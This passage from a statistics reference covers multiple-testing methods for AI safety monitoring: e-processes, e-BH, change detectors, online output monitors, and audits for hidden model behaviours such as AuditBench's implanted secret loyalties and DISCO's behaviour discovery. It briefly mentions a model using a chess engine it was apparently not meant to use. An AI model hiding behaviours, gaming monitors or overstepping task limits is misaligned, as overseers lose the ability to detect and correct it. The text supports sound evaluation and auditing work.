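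Randomization does not require such knowledge. Xu and colleagues apply it to e-closure by randomly rounding the e-value of each subset up or down. No list requires an e-value above $1/\alpha$, so they either raise each e-value to $1/\alpha$ or lower it to the smallest value that keeps the already valid lists valid. They set the probabilities so that the average does not increase, and use a single random number to round the e-values of all subsets. Every valid list remains valid, and more lists may become valid.

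On the panel, closed e-BH with this rounding would flag six or more indicators in about 11% of draws and three in the rest. In about one draw in 600, it would flag all 20, including the four with no bad runs. The FDR is still at most 0.10, but it would be hard to justify halting a release over a flag that depended on the random number. Two auditors with the same data could also get different lists, and a developer who wanted fewer flags could keep drawing until only three indicators were flagged. If randomization is used for a release decision, an outside party should draw the number once and record it.

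## Indicators watched over time

The procedures described so far test a panel of indicators once. A developer with a deployed model runs the same tests every week and checks the results each time, ready to act as soon as they look bad.

### Weekly looks at a p-value

Suppose an indicator has a true rate of exactly 1%. Each week the developer adds 100 runs and recomputes the binomial p-value from all the runs so far. At a level of 0.10, the cut-offs are 3 bad runs in the first 100, 5 in 200, 6 in 300 and 8 in 400. The chance of a false alarm is at most 8.3% at any single look, but the chance of at least one false alarm over the four looks is 15%. If the developer keeps looking indefinitely, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

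Statisticians have warned since the 1940s against testing data repeatedly as they accumulate and stopping once the result is significant. One of them called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* simulated checking a trial 100 times as each group grew from 10 to 1,000 pupils. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave a false positive 37.6% of the time.

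### A bet that continues

The e-values from the invented panel extend to weekly data. The sceptic who bet on each of the 100 runs keeps betting, and the wealth after week $t$ is the product of the weekly likelihood ratios. For example, one of the indicators with 4 bad runs might have 2, 5, 1 and 4 bad runs in the next four weeks.

| Week | Bad runs in 100 | Likelihood ratio for the week | Wealth so far |
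|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 62.1 | 325 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.084 | 27 |
| 5 | 4 | 11.9 | 327 |

This running product is an e-process, meaning that its value $E_\tau$ is an e-value for every stopping time $\tau$. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the information available at that moment. "Stop when the wealth reaches 200" is a stopping time, but "stop in the week before the wealth falls" is not.

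The product has this property because, if the null is true, each week's likelihood ratio averages at most 1 whatever happened before:

$$\mathbb{E}(E_t \mid \text{past}) \le E_{t-1}.$$

The sceptic starts with one dollar, can't borrow, and never faces a favourable bet, so no rule for leaving the game makes it profitable on average. For a sceptic who leaves as soon as the wealth reaches $c$, Markov's inequality therefore gives

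$$\Pr(E_t \ge c \text{ for some } t) \le \frac1c,$$

which is Ville's inequality. A harmless indicator has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, even if the developer looks every week forever.

The protection reduces power somewhat. In the simulated school trial, three e-processes with a permitted error of 5% had false positive rates of about 2%, partly because the trial ended at 1,000 pupils per group. One of them detected a real effect in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, 48% by 400 and 92% by 1,000.

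The choice of bet also matters more than it did for a single batch. Betting on a rate of 5% makes money in the long run only if the true rate is above about 2.5%. If an indicator had 2 bad runs every week, double what the developer tolerates, this bet would multiply its wealth by 0.44 each week and the indicator would never fire. Ramdas and colleagues describe the usual remedy of dividing the initial dollar among several bets. If half the dollar were bet on a rate of 2% and half on 5%, that indicator's wealth would reach 200 in week 16, and the wealth of an indicator with 5 bad runs a week would still reach 200 in week 2.

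### Twenty e-processes, one decision to stop

If each of the 20 indicators has an e-process, the developer can apply e-BH to their current values every week. With α = 0.10, the threshold at rank $k$ is $200/k$, as before. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) notes that the FDR is then controlled at any stopping time, because the 20 stopped values are e-values and e-BH tolerates any dependence among them. The developer may stop, for example, when the third indicator fires or when the budget runs out.

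An e-process built from one indicator's data is valid for stopping rules that use only that data. It may not be valid when the information available to the stopping rule includes the rest of the panel, which the developer also watches. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that the other indicators can contain information about an indicator's future data.

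Their example has two streams of fair coin tosses, and the second stream shows each toss in the first stream one step early. A gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets on heads in the first stream. Each toss multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 for heads or 0.5 for tails. After one toss, the gambler looks at the second stream and stays for another toss only if it will be heads. The four equally likely values of the final wealth are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, which average 1.25. The stopped wealth is therefore not an e-value, although every bet was fair to somebody who saw only the first stream.

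A panel could have this fault if a judge model scores the same transcripts for deception this week and for sycophancy next week. High deception scores may predict high sycophancy scores, in which case the developer can tell in advance whether the next sycophancy bet is likely to win.

Wang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if each week's results, given that week's prompts, are independent of everything observed earlier on any indicator. Results within a week can depend on one another in any way. The developer can also choose next week's prompts based on past results, as long as the null limits the rate for every prompt and not just on average. Fresh runs scored promptly on all indicators come close to meeting the independence condition. A judge that stays too severe for a month violates it, and would also make the individual e-processes unreliable.

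### Flags that disappear

Another problem is that an indicator can lose its flag. In the worked example, if no other indicator is close to firing, the indicator fires in week 3 with a wealth of 325, loses its flag in week 4 when its wealth falls to 27, and regains it in week 5. An indicator can also lose its flag because another indicator's evidence weakened, since the threshold depends on how many others fire.

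Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that nobody should have to regret collecting more data. A "carefree" procedure would use each e-process's highest value so far, so that a flag stays once it is raised. This is valid for a single hypothesis because Ville's inequality covers the highest value, but with several hypotheses, e-BH applied to the highest values can exceed its false discovery rate level.

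In one counterexample, two true nulls have e-processes that both start at $1/(2\alpha)$ with probability $2\alpha$ and at 0 otherwise. At each step, three outcomes are equally likely: both halve, the first doubles while the second halves, or the second doubles while the first halves. Each e-process has mean 1 at every step. But the two tend to peak at different times, so using both peaks combines evidence that was never present at the same time. The simulated FDR is about 1.08α, above the target of α, and closed e-BH fails in the same way.

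An adjuster repairs both this problem and the leak between indicators. It is an increasing function $A$ with

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{A(x)}{x^2}\,dx \le 1,$$

and applying it to the highest value so far gives an e-process again, whatever else the developer has seen. One example is $\sqrt{x}-1$. The price is steep, since an indicator that fires alone would need a peak of 40,401 instead of 200. Tavyrikov and colleagues found an appreciable loss of power with 200 correlated tests, where e-BH on the unadjusted peaks had stayed below its level anyway.

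Results earlier in this reference give repairs that require a smaller peak. Substituting $p = 1/x$ turns the condition on $A$ into the condition for a calibrator, so an adjuster is a calibrator applied to the p-value $1/\text{peak}$. Ville's inequality makes that p-value valid at all times, so the developer can use it in BY or Holm. With BY, the peak at rank $k$ must reach $720/k$. With Holm, the peak must reach 200 for the first flag and 190 for the second, and the chance of ever raising a false flag is at most 10%. The indicator in the example would fire under Holm in week 3 and stay flagged.

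### Indicators that keep arriving

Developers also add indicators as they discover new kinds of misbehaviour, so $m$ may have no final value. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, replace the equal shares $1/m$ with weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$, fixed in advance, that add up to at most 1. After $t$ indicators have arrived, online e-BH finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ of them satisfy

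$$E_i \ge \frac{1}{k\,\alpha\,\gamma_i},$$

and flags those. A later arrival can turn an unflagged indicator into a flagged one, but never the reverse.

One choice is $\gamma_i = 1/(i(i+1))$, which sums to 1 over an infinite list. At α = 0.10, the third indicator then needs an e-value of $120/k$, the fifth $300/k$ and the twentieth $4{,}200/k$. If the third has 5 bad runs, for an e-value of 62.1, and the first two have 2 or fewer, the third does not fire at first because 62.1 is below 120. If the fourth then looks harmless and the fifth has 6 bad runs (324), the third and fifth both fire, because $k = 2$ lowers their thresholds to 60 and 150. If the twentieth has 7 bad runs (1,687), it also fires, because the two earlier flags lower its threshold from 4,200 to 1,400.

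The proof is the e-BH proof with $\gamma_i$ in place of $1/m$. At every moment, the false discovery proportion is at most $\alpha\sum\gamma_iE_i$, where the sum is over the true nulls and doesn't change over time. So the highest proportion ever reached has an expected value of at most α, under arbitrary dependence. This result requires each indicator's e-value to stay fixed after it arrives.

Some decisions can't wait for later indicators. An older rule, e-LOND, flags the $t$-th indicator on arrival if its e-value is at least $1/(\alpha\gamma_t(r+1))$, where $r$ is the number of earlier indicators that have fired. It would have flagged only the fifth indicator in the example, and Fischer and colleagues prove that online e-BH always flags at least as many indicators as e-LOND. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026)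 strengthens e-LOND while keeping decisions immediate. With the weights above, if the first indicator has fired, the paper's closed version of e-LOND requires an e-value of 10 for the second, while e-LOND requires 30.

### Above the limit, or changed?

So far the null has been that an indicator's rate stays at or below 1%. A developer may instead want to know whether the rate has changed since a baseline, such as the last release. The answers can differ, because a rate can rise from 0.1% to 0.8% without exceeding the 1% limit, or stay at 3% all along and exceed it without changing.

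An ordinary e-process is slow to detect late changes, even large ones. While the true rate is 1%, the sceptic who bets on 5% typically loses about 92% of the remaining money each week. If the rate jumps to 5% after a year, the sceptic needs about 32 weeks to win back the losses and reach 200, compared with two weeks for a new bet.

An e-detector avoids this by starting a new bet every week. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define it as a nonnegative process $M_t$ that satisfies

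$$\mathbb{E}(M_\tau) \le \mathbb{E}(\tau)$$

for every stopping time when nothing has changed. Its permitted average grows by one dollar a week, the price of the new bet. If $L_t$ is the week's likelihood ratio, the two standard versions, both starting from 0, are

$$M_t = (M_{t-1}+1)\,L_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_t = \max(M_{t-1},1)\,L_t.$$

The first, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, adds up the bets from all starting weeks. The second, CUSUM, keeps only the best one.

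If the alarm is set at $M_t \ge 1{,}000$, the average wait for a false alarm (the average run length) is at least 1,000 weeks, because $M_\tau$ is at least 1,000 at the alarm and its average can't exceed the average wait. If, after a quiet year, the indicator has 5 bad runs each week, the Shiryaev–Roberts version rises from about 0.1 to 68 in the first week and to 4,300 in the second, which triggers the alarm.

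The method doesn't need a full model of the data. Shin and colleagues applied it to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. It detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

### Why the false discovery rate needs an end date

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that a finite average run length conflicts with FDR control. If nothing ever changes and the average wait for a false alarm is finite, an alarm is certain to come eventually. If a developer stops at that alarm, every flag on the list is false, so the FDR at that stopping time is 100%, even if the average wait is 10,000 weeks.

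To keep the FDR at 10% at every stopping time, a procedure must therefore have at least a 90% chance of never raising an alarm when nothing changes. This means it has to require stronger evidence for an alarm as time passes. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) describe procedures whose thresholds keep rising, and point out that the worst-case average detection delay can't be finite.

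The delay in practice depends on the size of the change. One valid e-process divides one dollar among all possible starting weeks, giving week $j$ a share of $1/(j(j+1))$. A bet starting in week 52 therefore gets 1/2,756 of a dollar. Making up for this small stake takes about two extra weeks if the rate jumps to 5%, but about 20 extra weeks if it rises to 2% and the sceptic bets on 2%.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a weaker criterion, error over patience (EOP):

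$$\text{EOP} = \sup_{\text{changepoints}}\;\sup_{\tau}\;\frac{\text{error rate at } \tau}{\mathbb{E}(\tau)}.$$

The error rate can be the FDR, the FWER or the expected number of false flags. The changepoints are the times when the indicators change, if they do, and $\tau$ ranges over stopping times with a finite average. If the EOP is at most $a$, a developer who monitors for $B$ weeks on average has an error rate of at most $aB$.

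The e-d-BH procedure applies the e-BH rule to e-detectors at level $a$. The e-BH proof carries over, except that the e-detector of an unchanged indicator has an expected value of at most $\mathbb{E}(\tau)$ instead of 1, so the FDR is at most $a\,\mathbb{E}(\tau)$. The e-detectors must remain valid when the stopping rule uses data from the whole panel, a requirement that stopped e-BH shares.

To limit the FDR to 10% over a year of weekly looks, the developer sets $a = 0.10/52$, and the bar at rank $k$ is $10{,}400/k$. An indicator that jumps to 5 bad runs a week reaches 10,400 in the third week at that rate, whenever the jump comes. If the developer keeps monitoring for a second year at the same bar, the FDR limit over the two years is 20%.

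An FDR guarantee is easier to obtain for dates fixed in advance, because $M_t/t$ is an e-value at any fixed $t$. But it doesn't cover the date of the first alarm, which matters most. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams of 400 observations. When no stream changed, an older method that guarantees an FDR of at most 5% at fixed dates produced a false first report in 91% of runs, compared with 2.7% for e-d-BH. In a second simulation, 10 or 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at observation 101.

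| Method | Chance of any alarm when nothing changes | Observations needed to flag 80% of 10 changed streams | Same for 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| One fixed bar for every stream (Bonferroni) | 3.1% | 103.8 | 112.0 |
| e-BH on $M_t/t$ | 5.9% | 77.1 | 68.3 |
| Separate detectors, no correction for their number | 97.0% | 61.3 | 67.9 |

Correcting for 100 streams delayed e-d-BH by 9 to 23 observations, which seems worthwhile to avoid a near-certain false alarm.

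### A simple threshold against e-processes

A monitor can also check a single output while a language model is still writing it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested whether e-processes are worth using for this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026). Their simple monitor tracks a safety score from a second model and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They use labelled examples to set the threshold so that the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm stays below a target, either on average over calibration sets or with high probability.

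The competing method was *E-valuator* (2025), which trains a classifier for each step to estimate how many times more likely the scores so far are for a bad output than for a good one. One version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches $1/\alpha$, a threshold based on Ville's inequality. The other sets its threshold using additional labelled examples.

The monitors had to catch wrong solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B gave to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitors also had to catch harmful content in single responses (the FineHarm data set) and in longer conversations where people tried to provoke harmful responses from a model (Anthropic's red-teaming data).

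False alarm rates stayed within their targets, except that the $1/\alpha$ version of *E-valuator* exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. This can happen because Ville's inequality applies to the true likelihood ratio, and an estimated one need not be an e-process.

On the mathematics problems, the simple monitors caught wrong solutions about halfway through. The e-process monitors caught somewhat more, but much later. The simple monitors were also faster on harmful content. They caught the most on FineHarm, while the recalibrated e-process monitor caught the most in the conversations. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the bad outputs that each monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult late cases will look slower, which may explain part of the gap in speed.

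The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of monitor. On FineHarm, whose scoring model had been trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful responses, but in the conversations they caught less than 80%. At a target false alarm rate of 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of the errors in Mistral's solutions when they used an external score, but only about 50% when they used Mistral's own confidence in its words.

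These results don't apply directly to the weekly panel. The simple monitor needs labelled examples that resemble the outputs it will check, and a new model version or a new kind of user can invalidate its threshold. The panel's e-processes don't need such examples, because the tolerated rate of 1% defines the null. The monitors' guarantee also applies to each output separately. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a service with a million safe conversations a day would interrupt about 50,000.

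## An experiment in finding behaviour patterns in generative models

Every procedure so far starts from a list of indicators chosen in advance. A developer may also want to find behaviour in a model that nobody has listed, and can use a second AI model to question the first and report what it notices. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, checked how many such reports are true and tried to limit the share that are false. Google DeepMind published the work in November 2026.

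### Patterns and striking examples

The paper defines behaviour discovery as a search for patterns in a target model. Each pattern comes with a null hypothesis that data can reject. For example, one null is that the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time when asked to summarise a famous novel. The search method can send the target a fixed number of queries, then returns a list of rejected nulls.

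A single 300-word summary doesn't establish a pattern, because it is almost no evidence of how often the model writes at that length. Much automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) looks for single examples like this. Madras and colleagues argue that patterns may be more useful for repairs, but a search model can easily infer a false pattern from two or three memorable answers.

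Other audits do not measure this kind of error. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and had an investigator agent make ten guesses about each model. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the other nine were wrong. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) does control false alarms, and lets the auditor choose each test case based on earlier results. But it tests one global null hypothesis, that no sizeable group of inputs falls below a required performance, so a rejection need not identify the weakness.

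### Five tasks and five ways to search

The DeepMind experiments used two text tasks and three image tasks.

| Task | What the search looks for | Typical null | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | Dishes whose recipes are shorter in English than in French | English is shorter at most 10% of the time | 900 |
| Hedging | Disputed topics on which the model expresses no doubt | At most 33% of answers lack hedging words | 600 |
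| Cats | Prompts that produce orange cats without asking for a colour | At most 20% of cats are orange | 400 |
| Handedness | Activities for which the model draws right-handed people | At least 10% are left-handed | 400 |
| Symmetry | Patterns the model mirrors unusually well or badly | The success rate is 90% | 400 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each ran the word count search, and Gemini models ran the other searches. The paper's tables list Gemini models as the targets, except for hedging, where the target is GPT-4o mini. But the paper also quotes symmetry claims about a second target, OpenAI's gpt-image-2.

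Five existing search methods served as baselines:

- Self-report asks the target to describe its own behaviour and sends no test queries.
- Uniform probing spreads the queries evenly over fixed categories.
- Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories and asks each query more than once.
- Adaptive red teaming writes small batches of difficult queries, each based on the answers to the last batch.
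- The investigator agent keeps a log of all queries and answers, and uses it to choose new queries and write its final claims.

None of them runs a statistical test. The search model, or a simple comparison of observed rates, decides what counts as a discovery.

### Estimating the FDR without an answer key

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so the experimenters tried to replicate every claim. For each claim, a verifier model wrote 100 new queries, ran a test and computed a p-value. A claim counted as a true discovery if its p-value was at most 0.05.

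The share of claims that fail this test is a simple estimate of the FDR, but it counts small real effects as false. Suppose English recipes are shorter 15% of the time and the null allows 10%. Significance then requires at least 16 shorter recipes in 100, so the replication will miss the effect more than half the time.

The main estimate therefore uses Storey's method, which doubles the share of p-values above 0.5. If four claims have p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30, two fail the simple test, but Storey's estimate is 0%. If the last p-value were 0.80 instead, the estimate would be 50%. The actual calculation randomizes the p-values to make them uniform under the null. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) describes Storey's estimate as an upper bound on average. The estimate can greatly overstate the FDR when claims are badly wrong, because their p-values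 are nearly always above 0.5 and each one counts double.

However, capping the estimate at 100% can make it too low for short lists. If a list contains one false claim with a uniform p-value, the uncapped estimate is 200% half the time and 0% otherwise, so it averages the correct 100%, while the capped estimate averages 50%.

Replication also can't remove errors that the search and the verification share. The same models did both, so a model that misidentifies which hand a person is using may make the same mistake both times.

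### Testing the claims again with e-BH

Without error control, most average FDRs were between 0.4 and 1. The first remedy was to add e-BH to each method. Half the queries went to the search and half to fresh tests of the claims it produced. A calibrator turned each new p-value into an e-value, and boosted e-BH at α = 0.10 determined which claims to keep. The table gives averages for text tasks, then image tasks.

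| Search method | FDR alone | FDR with e-BH | True discoveries per run, alone | True discoveries per run, with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 / 0.67 | 0.01 / 0.19 | 1.0 / 3.6 | 0.5 / 2.4 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.02 / 0.07 | 1.3 / 2.0 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 2.2 / 2.6 | 1.5 / 1.4 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.00 / 0.10 | 3.1 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 2.7 |
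| Investigator agent | 0.27 / 0.53 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 3.0 / 2.4 |

The averages don't show how widely the FDR varied between search models. On word count, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.83 with Gemini and 0.08 with Claude. In a typical false claim, an investigator agent reported that gpt-image-2 mirrors half-hidden Chinese characters correctly less than 90% of the time. In the replication, gpt-image-2 succeeded 95 times out of 100.

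e-BH generally brought the FDR to around the target or below it, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. The FDR stayed too high on handedness for self-report (0.29), adaptive red teaming (0.21) and repeated-sample probing (0.20), where even the lower ends of the 95% intervals were above 0.10. Madras and colleagues suspect that some claims were too vague to test properly. The e-value theorem does not protect against errors that arise when the first test and the replication measure different things.

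Part of the lost power was probably avoidable. Each claim had its own fresh queries, and a fixed model without memory answers each query independently. Once the search had ended, the p-values were therefore close to independent, and plain BH would have been enough. Holm would have worked even without independence. With eight claims and the calibrator $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, boosted e-BH at 0.10 flags a lone claim only if its p-value is at most about 0.0009, while BH and Holm flag it at 0.0125 or below.

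### How DISCO works

The paper's own method, DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes), tests claims during the search instead of afterwards. It repeats the first five of these steps until the queries run out:

1. A search model chooses a claim, either a new one or an earlier one that is still open.
2. If the claim is new, a helper model fixes its null and statistical test before any queries exist.
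3. A separate model call writes a batch of 20 to 50 new queries. It sees the task, the claim and the claim's earlier queries, but no answers.
4. The target answers, and the test gives a p-value $p$. DISCO multiplies the claim's e-process, which starts at 1, by $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$. For $\kappa = 0.5$, this is the calibrator $0.5/\sqrt{p}$.
5. DISCO freezes the claim, ending its testing, if the e-process has reached a level $e_{\max}$ or the claim has had $n_{\max}$ rounds.
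6. At the end, e-BH runs on all the claims that DISCO actually tested.

With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $e_{\max} = 50$, p-values of 0.01 and 0.0025 multiply the e-process by 5 and then by 10, so the claim freezes after two rounds.

DISCO gains power in the last step. With 900 queries in batches of 30, a search can test at most 30 claims, and ordinary e-BH would have to set $m$ to 30. At α = 0.10, three claims with e-values of 50 would then fall below the threshold of 300/3 = 100. If the search tested only 12 claims, DISCO's threshold would be 120/3 = 40, and all three would pass.

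Using the actual number of claims as $m$ would normally break the e-BH proof, which treats $m$ as fixed. Suppose a searcher tests up to 20 false claims in turn and stops as soon as e-BH, applied to the claims tested so far, flags one. The $k$-th claim has an e-value of $10k$ with probability $1/(10k)$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. At α = 0.10, e-BH flags a single claim among $k$ if its e-value is at least $10k$, so the search ends with a false flag in 31% of runs.

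DISCO prevents this by hiding the data from the search model and clearing its memory before each round. The model receives the earlier claims, how many rounds each has had, and a coarse bin for each e-process, such as "below 50" or "50 or more". Given a false claim's bins, its exact e-value is then independent of how many claims the search goes on to test.

### What the bound pays for

Before the search begins, DISCO has the guarantee

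$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha E_A + \bar K\,P_H.$$

$\bar K$ is the largest possible number of claims. $P_H$ is the chance that the e-process of a true null reaches $e_{\max}$ within the permitted rounds. $E_A$ is the average e-value of a true null that has stayed below $e_{\max}$, taken at the number of rounds where this average is highest. $P_H$ and $E_A$ can be found by simulation if the p-values have a known distribution under the null.

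The first term covers false flags in runs where no true null reaches $e_{\max}$. With two bins, $E_A$ is at most 1 because it leaves out the largest e-values, so this term can be smaller than α. The second term covers runs where some true null reaches $e_{\max}$, and the proof treats every flag in those runs as false.

The paper gives examples for α = 0.05 and 30 possible claims:

| κ | $e_{\max}$ | Most rounds per claim | Bins | $P_H$ | $E_A$ | Bound | Tighter bound |
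|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 3 | 2 | 0.0026 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.068 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.00097 | 0.82 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 3 | 3 | 0.00056 | 5.3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 3 | 2 | 0.00006 | 1.00 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

In the first row, the second term is 30 × 0.0026 = 0.078, which is more than the whole target. The tighter bound uses the fact that 30 rounds are too few to give each of 30 claims three rounds. The third row shows how giving the search model more information weakens the guarantee. The extra bin can reveal that a claim's e-value is fairly high, and true nulls in that bin have an average e-value of 5.3. DISCO would then have to run e-BH at 0.0073 to guarantee 0.05.

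All these figures depend on knowing the null distribution of the p-values. If the p-values are valid but their null distribution is unknown, the paper's bound becomes $\alpha + \bar K/e_{\max}$, which is 0.65 for the first row.

A second guarantee depends on how many claims were tested and which bins they ended in, so DISCO can calculate it only after the search. The main experiments used this version with $e_{\max} = 50$ and at most three rounds, and dropped any claim whose e-process fell below 0.99. It limits the FDR to 0.10 if no true null's e-process reached 50. The chance that one did was at most about 4% on average for text tasks and 2% for image tasks. Adding this chance to 0.10 gives overall FDR limits of about 0.14 for text and 0.12 for images.

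The same calculation supports a simpler rule, which is to flag only the claims that reach 50. If no true null reaches 50, all of those claims are true, so the rule has an average FWER limit of about 4% on the text tasks. It requires neither e-BH nor hidden data. Most of the claims DISCO flagged probably reached 50, since lowering α from 0.10 to 0.025 reduced the average number of flags on text tasks only from 7.4 to 6.8.

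### Results

The first experiment simulated a search with known answers. Each possible claim was a point in space, and its success rate was 25% except near a few hidden centres, where it was higher. DISCO tested points in batches of 30 trials. The main comparison was BUW-eBH, which gives the search model access to everything but sets the number of claims in e-BH to the largest possible. Another method flagged any claim whose e-process reached 1/α, with no correction for the number of claims.

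Across 1,000 runs at each of four target FDR levels from 0.01 to 0.20, DISCO and BUW-eBH kept the FDR below the target, while the uncorrected method exceeded it at every level. DISCO found more of the hidden centres than BUW-eBH, especially when the guarantee was calculated after the search, but all three methods missed most of them.

The next table shows the average number of true discoveries per run with real models, again at α = 0.10.

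| Task and search model | DISCO | BUW-eBH | Best baseline with e-BH | Uncorrected threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count, Gemini | 7.7 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Word count, GPT-4o | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Word count, Claude | 6.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Hedging | 11.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| Cats | 6.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Handedness | 13.2 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| Symmetry | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

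DISCO made about 60% to 70% more discoveries than BUW-eBH on average, and its estimated FDR was at most 0.02 on every task. The comparison with the baselines is less fair because their lists had a preset maximum length. They submitted about 7.5 claims per run before e-BH, so they could hardly have matched 13 discoveries on handedness.

The DISCO figures are averages over two versions. One used three bins to hide the data from the search model. The other showed the model the exact e-values and summaries of the answers, but required a stricter final threshold. On text tasks, the first version made 8.9 true discoveries per run and the second made 5.3, so hiding the data did not reduce power overall.

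The uncorrected threshold also had an estimated FDR of only about 0.01 here, although it failed in the simulation. This is probably because large models proposed many true claims on these tasks, leaving few true nulls to cause false alarms. The correction matters most when true patterns are rare, as they were in the simulation and may be in a search for dangerous behaviour in a fairly safe model.

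### What carries over to danger indicators

Developers can most readily use the separation between searching and testing. Red teamers may look for suspicious behaviour however they like, as long as each suspicion is then written down as a null hypothesis and tested on new runs. Holm's procedure is enough for a fixed list of suspicions. DISCO becomes useful when runs are so expensive that the developer wants to decide during the search which suspicions should get more of them.

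Its success with recipe lengths and cat colours is weaker evidence that it would find sabotage or deception. Software can count words, but a model often has to judge whether an agent has deceived its user. The experiments also used single prompts, while many dangerous behaviours appear only over a long task. The *AuditBench* models would make a more relevant test, since their implanted behaviours are known. But a claim that matches no implanted behaviour could still be true, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's quirks.

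Rare behaviour would also require different settings. Suppose the tolerated rate is 1%, the true rate is 5% and each round has 30 queries. Then 21% of first rounds will have no bad runs. When that happens with $\kappa = 0.5$, the e-process falls below 0.99 and DISCO permanently drops a real danger. Two bad runs in 30 would multiply the e-process by only about 2.6 before randomization, compared with 7.9 for the likelihood ratio from the invented panel. A developer could use larger batches and likelihood ratios, but would have to recalculate $E_A$ and $P_H$.

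A search model that writes its own hypotheses can also fill its list of discoveries with variations of the same finding. If an image model almost always draws right-handed people, then hypotheses about writing, throwing and peeling fruit may each yield a separate true discovery. Each one lowers the e-BH threshold for the doubtful claims, just as the 40 certain flags did for the panel. DISCO's instructions discourage trivial variations, but its guarantee does not depend on whether the search model follows them.

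Finally, each null hypothesis concerns the prompts that one model writes to test it. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold when prompts are written another way, and leave that question to later work. In Hoang's chess test, adding a short definition stopped GPT-6 Astra from using an engine. Before acting on a discovered danger, a developer should therefore repeat the test with prompts from a different source and ideally a different judge.

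## Missed dangers, the choice of null, and invalid tests

The guarantees so far limit only false flags, not missed dangers. A procedure that never flags anything misses every danger, yet its FDR is zero at any nominal level and under any dependence. The number of dangers a panel misses depends on how large the dangers are, how many runs the developer does and where the cut-off falls.

### Missed dangers on the panel

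An indicator with a true rate of 5% has about a 44% chance of producing fewer than five bad runs in 100, in which case Bonferroni misses it. It has a 26% chance of producing fewer than four, in which case BH misses it too, unless most of the panel looks bad. Smaller dangers are harder to catch. At a true rate of 3%, three times what the developer tolerates, a cut-off of five bad runs catches the indicator 18% of the time, and a cut-off of four catches it 35% of the time.

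The chance of catching every danger falls as the number of dangers grows. If five of the 20 indicators have a true rate of 5% and their results are independent, a cut-off of 5 catches all five on about 6% of panels, and a cut-off of 4 does so on about 22%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety researchers should fix the power first. Their subject is harmful capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm with an AI model compared with ordinary tools such as web search. They measure it as a ratio,

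$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance without it}},$$

and treat an infinite ratio, where people could not do the task at all without the model, as a warning in its own right. Because overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm, they ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift of concern, for example $U = 5$, at α = 0.05. They also want lenient corrections for multiple testing, since Bonferroni can hide real risks, and they want researchers to publish raw and corrected p-values together.

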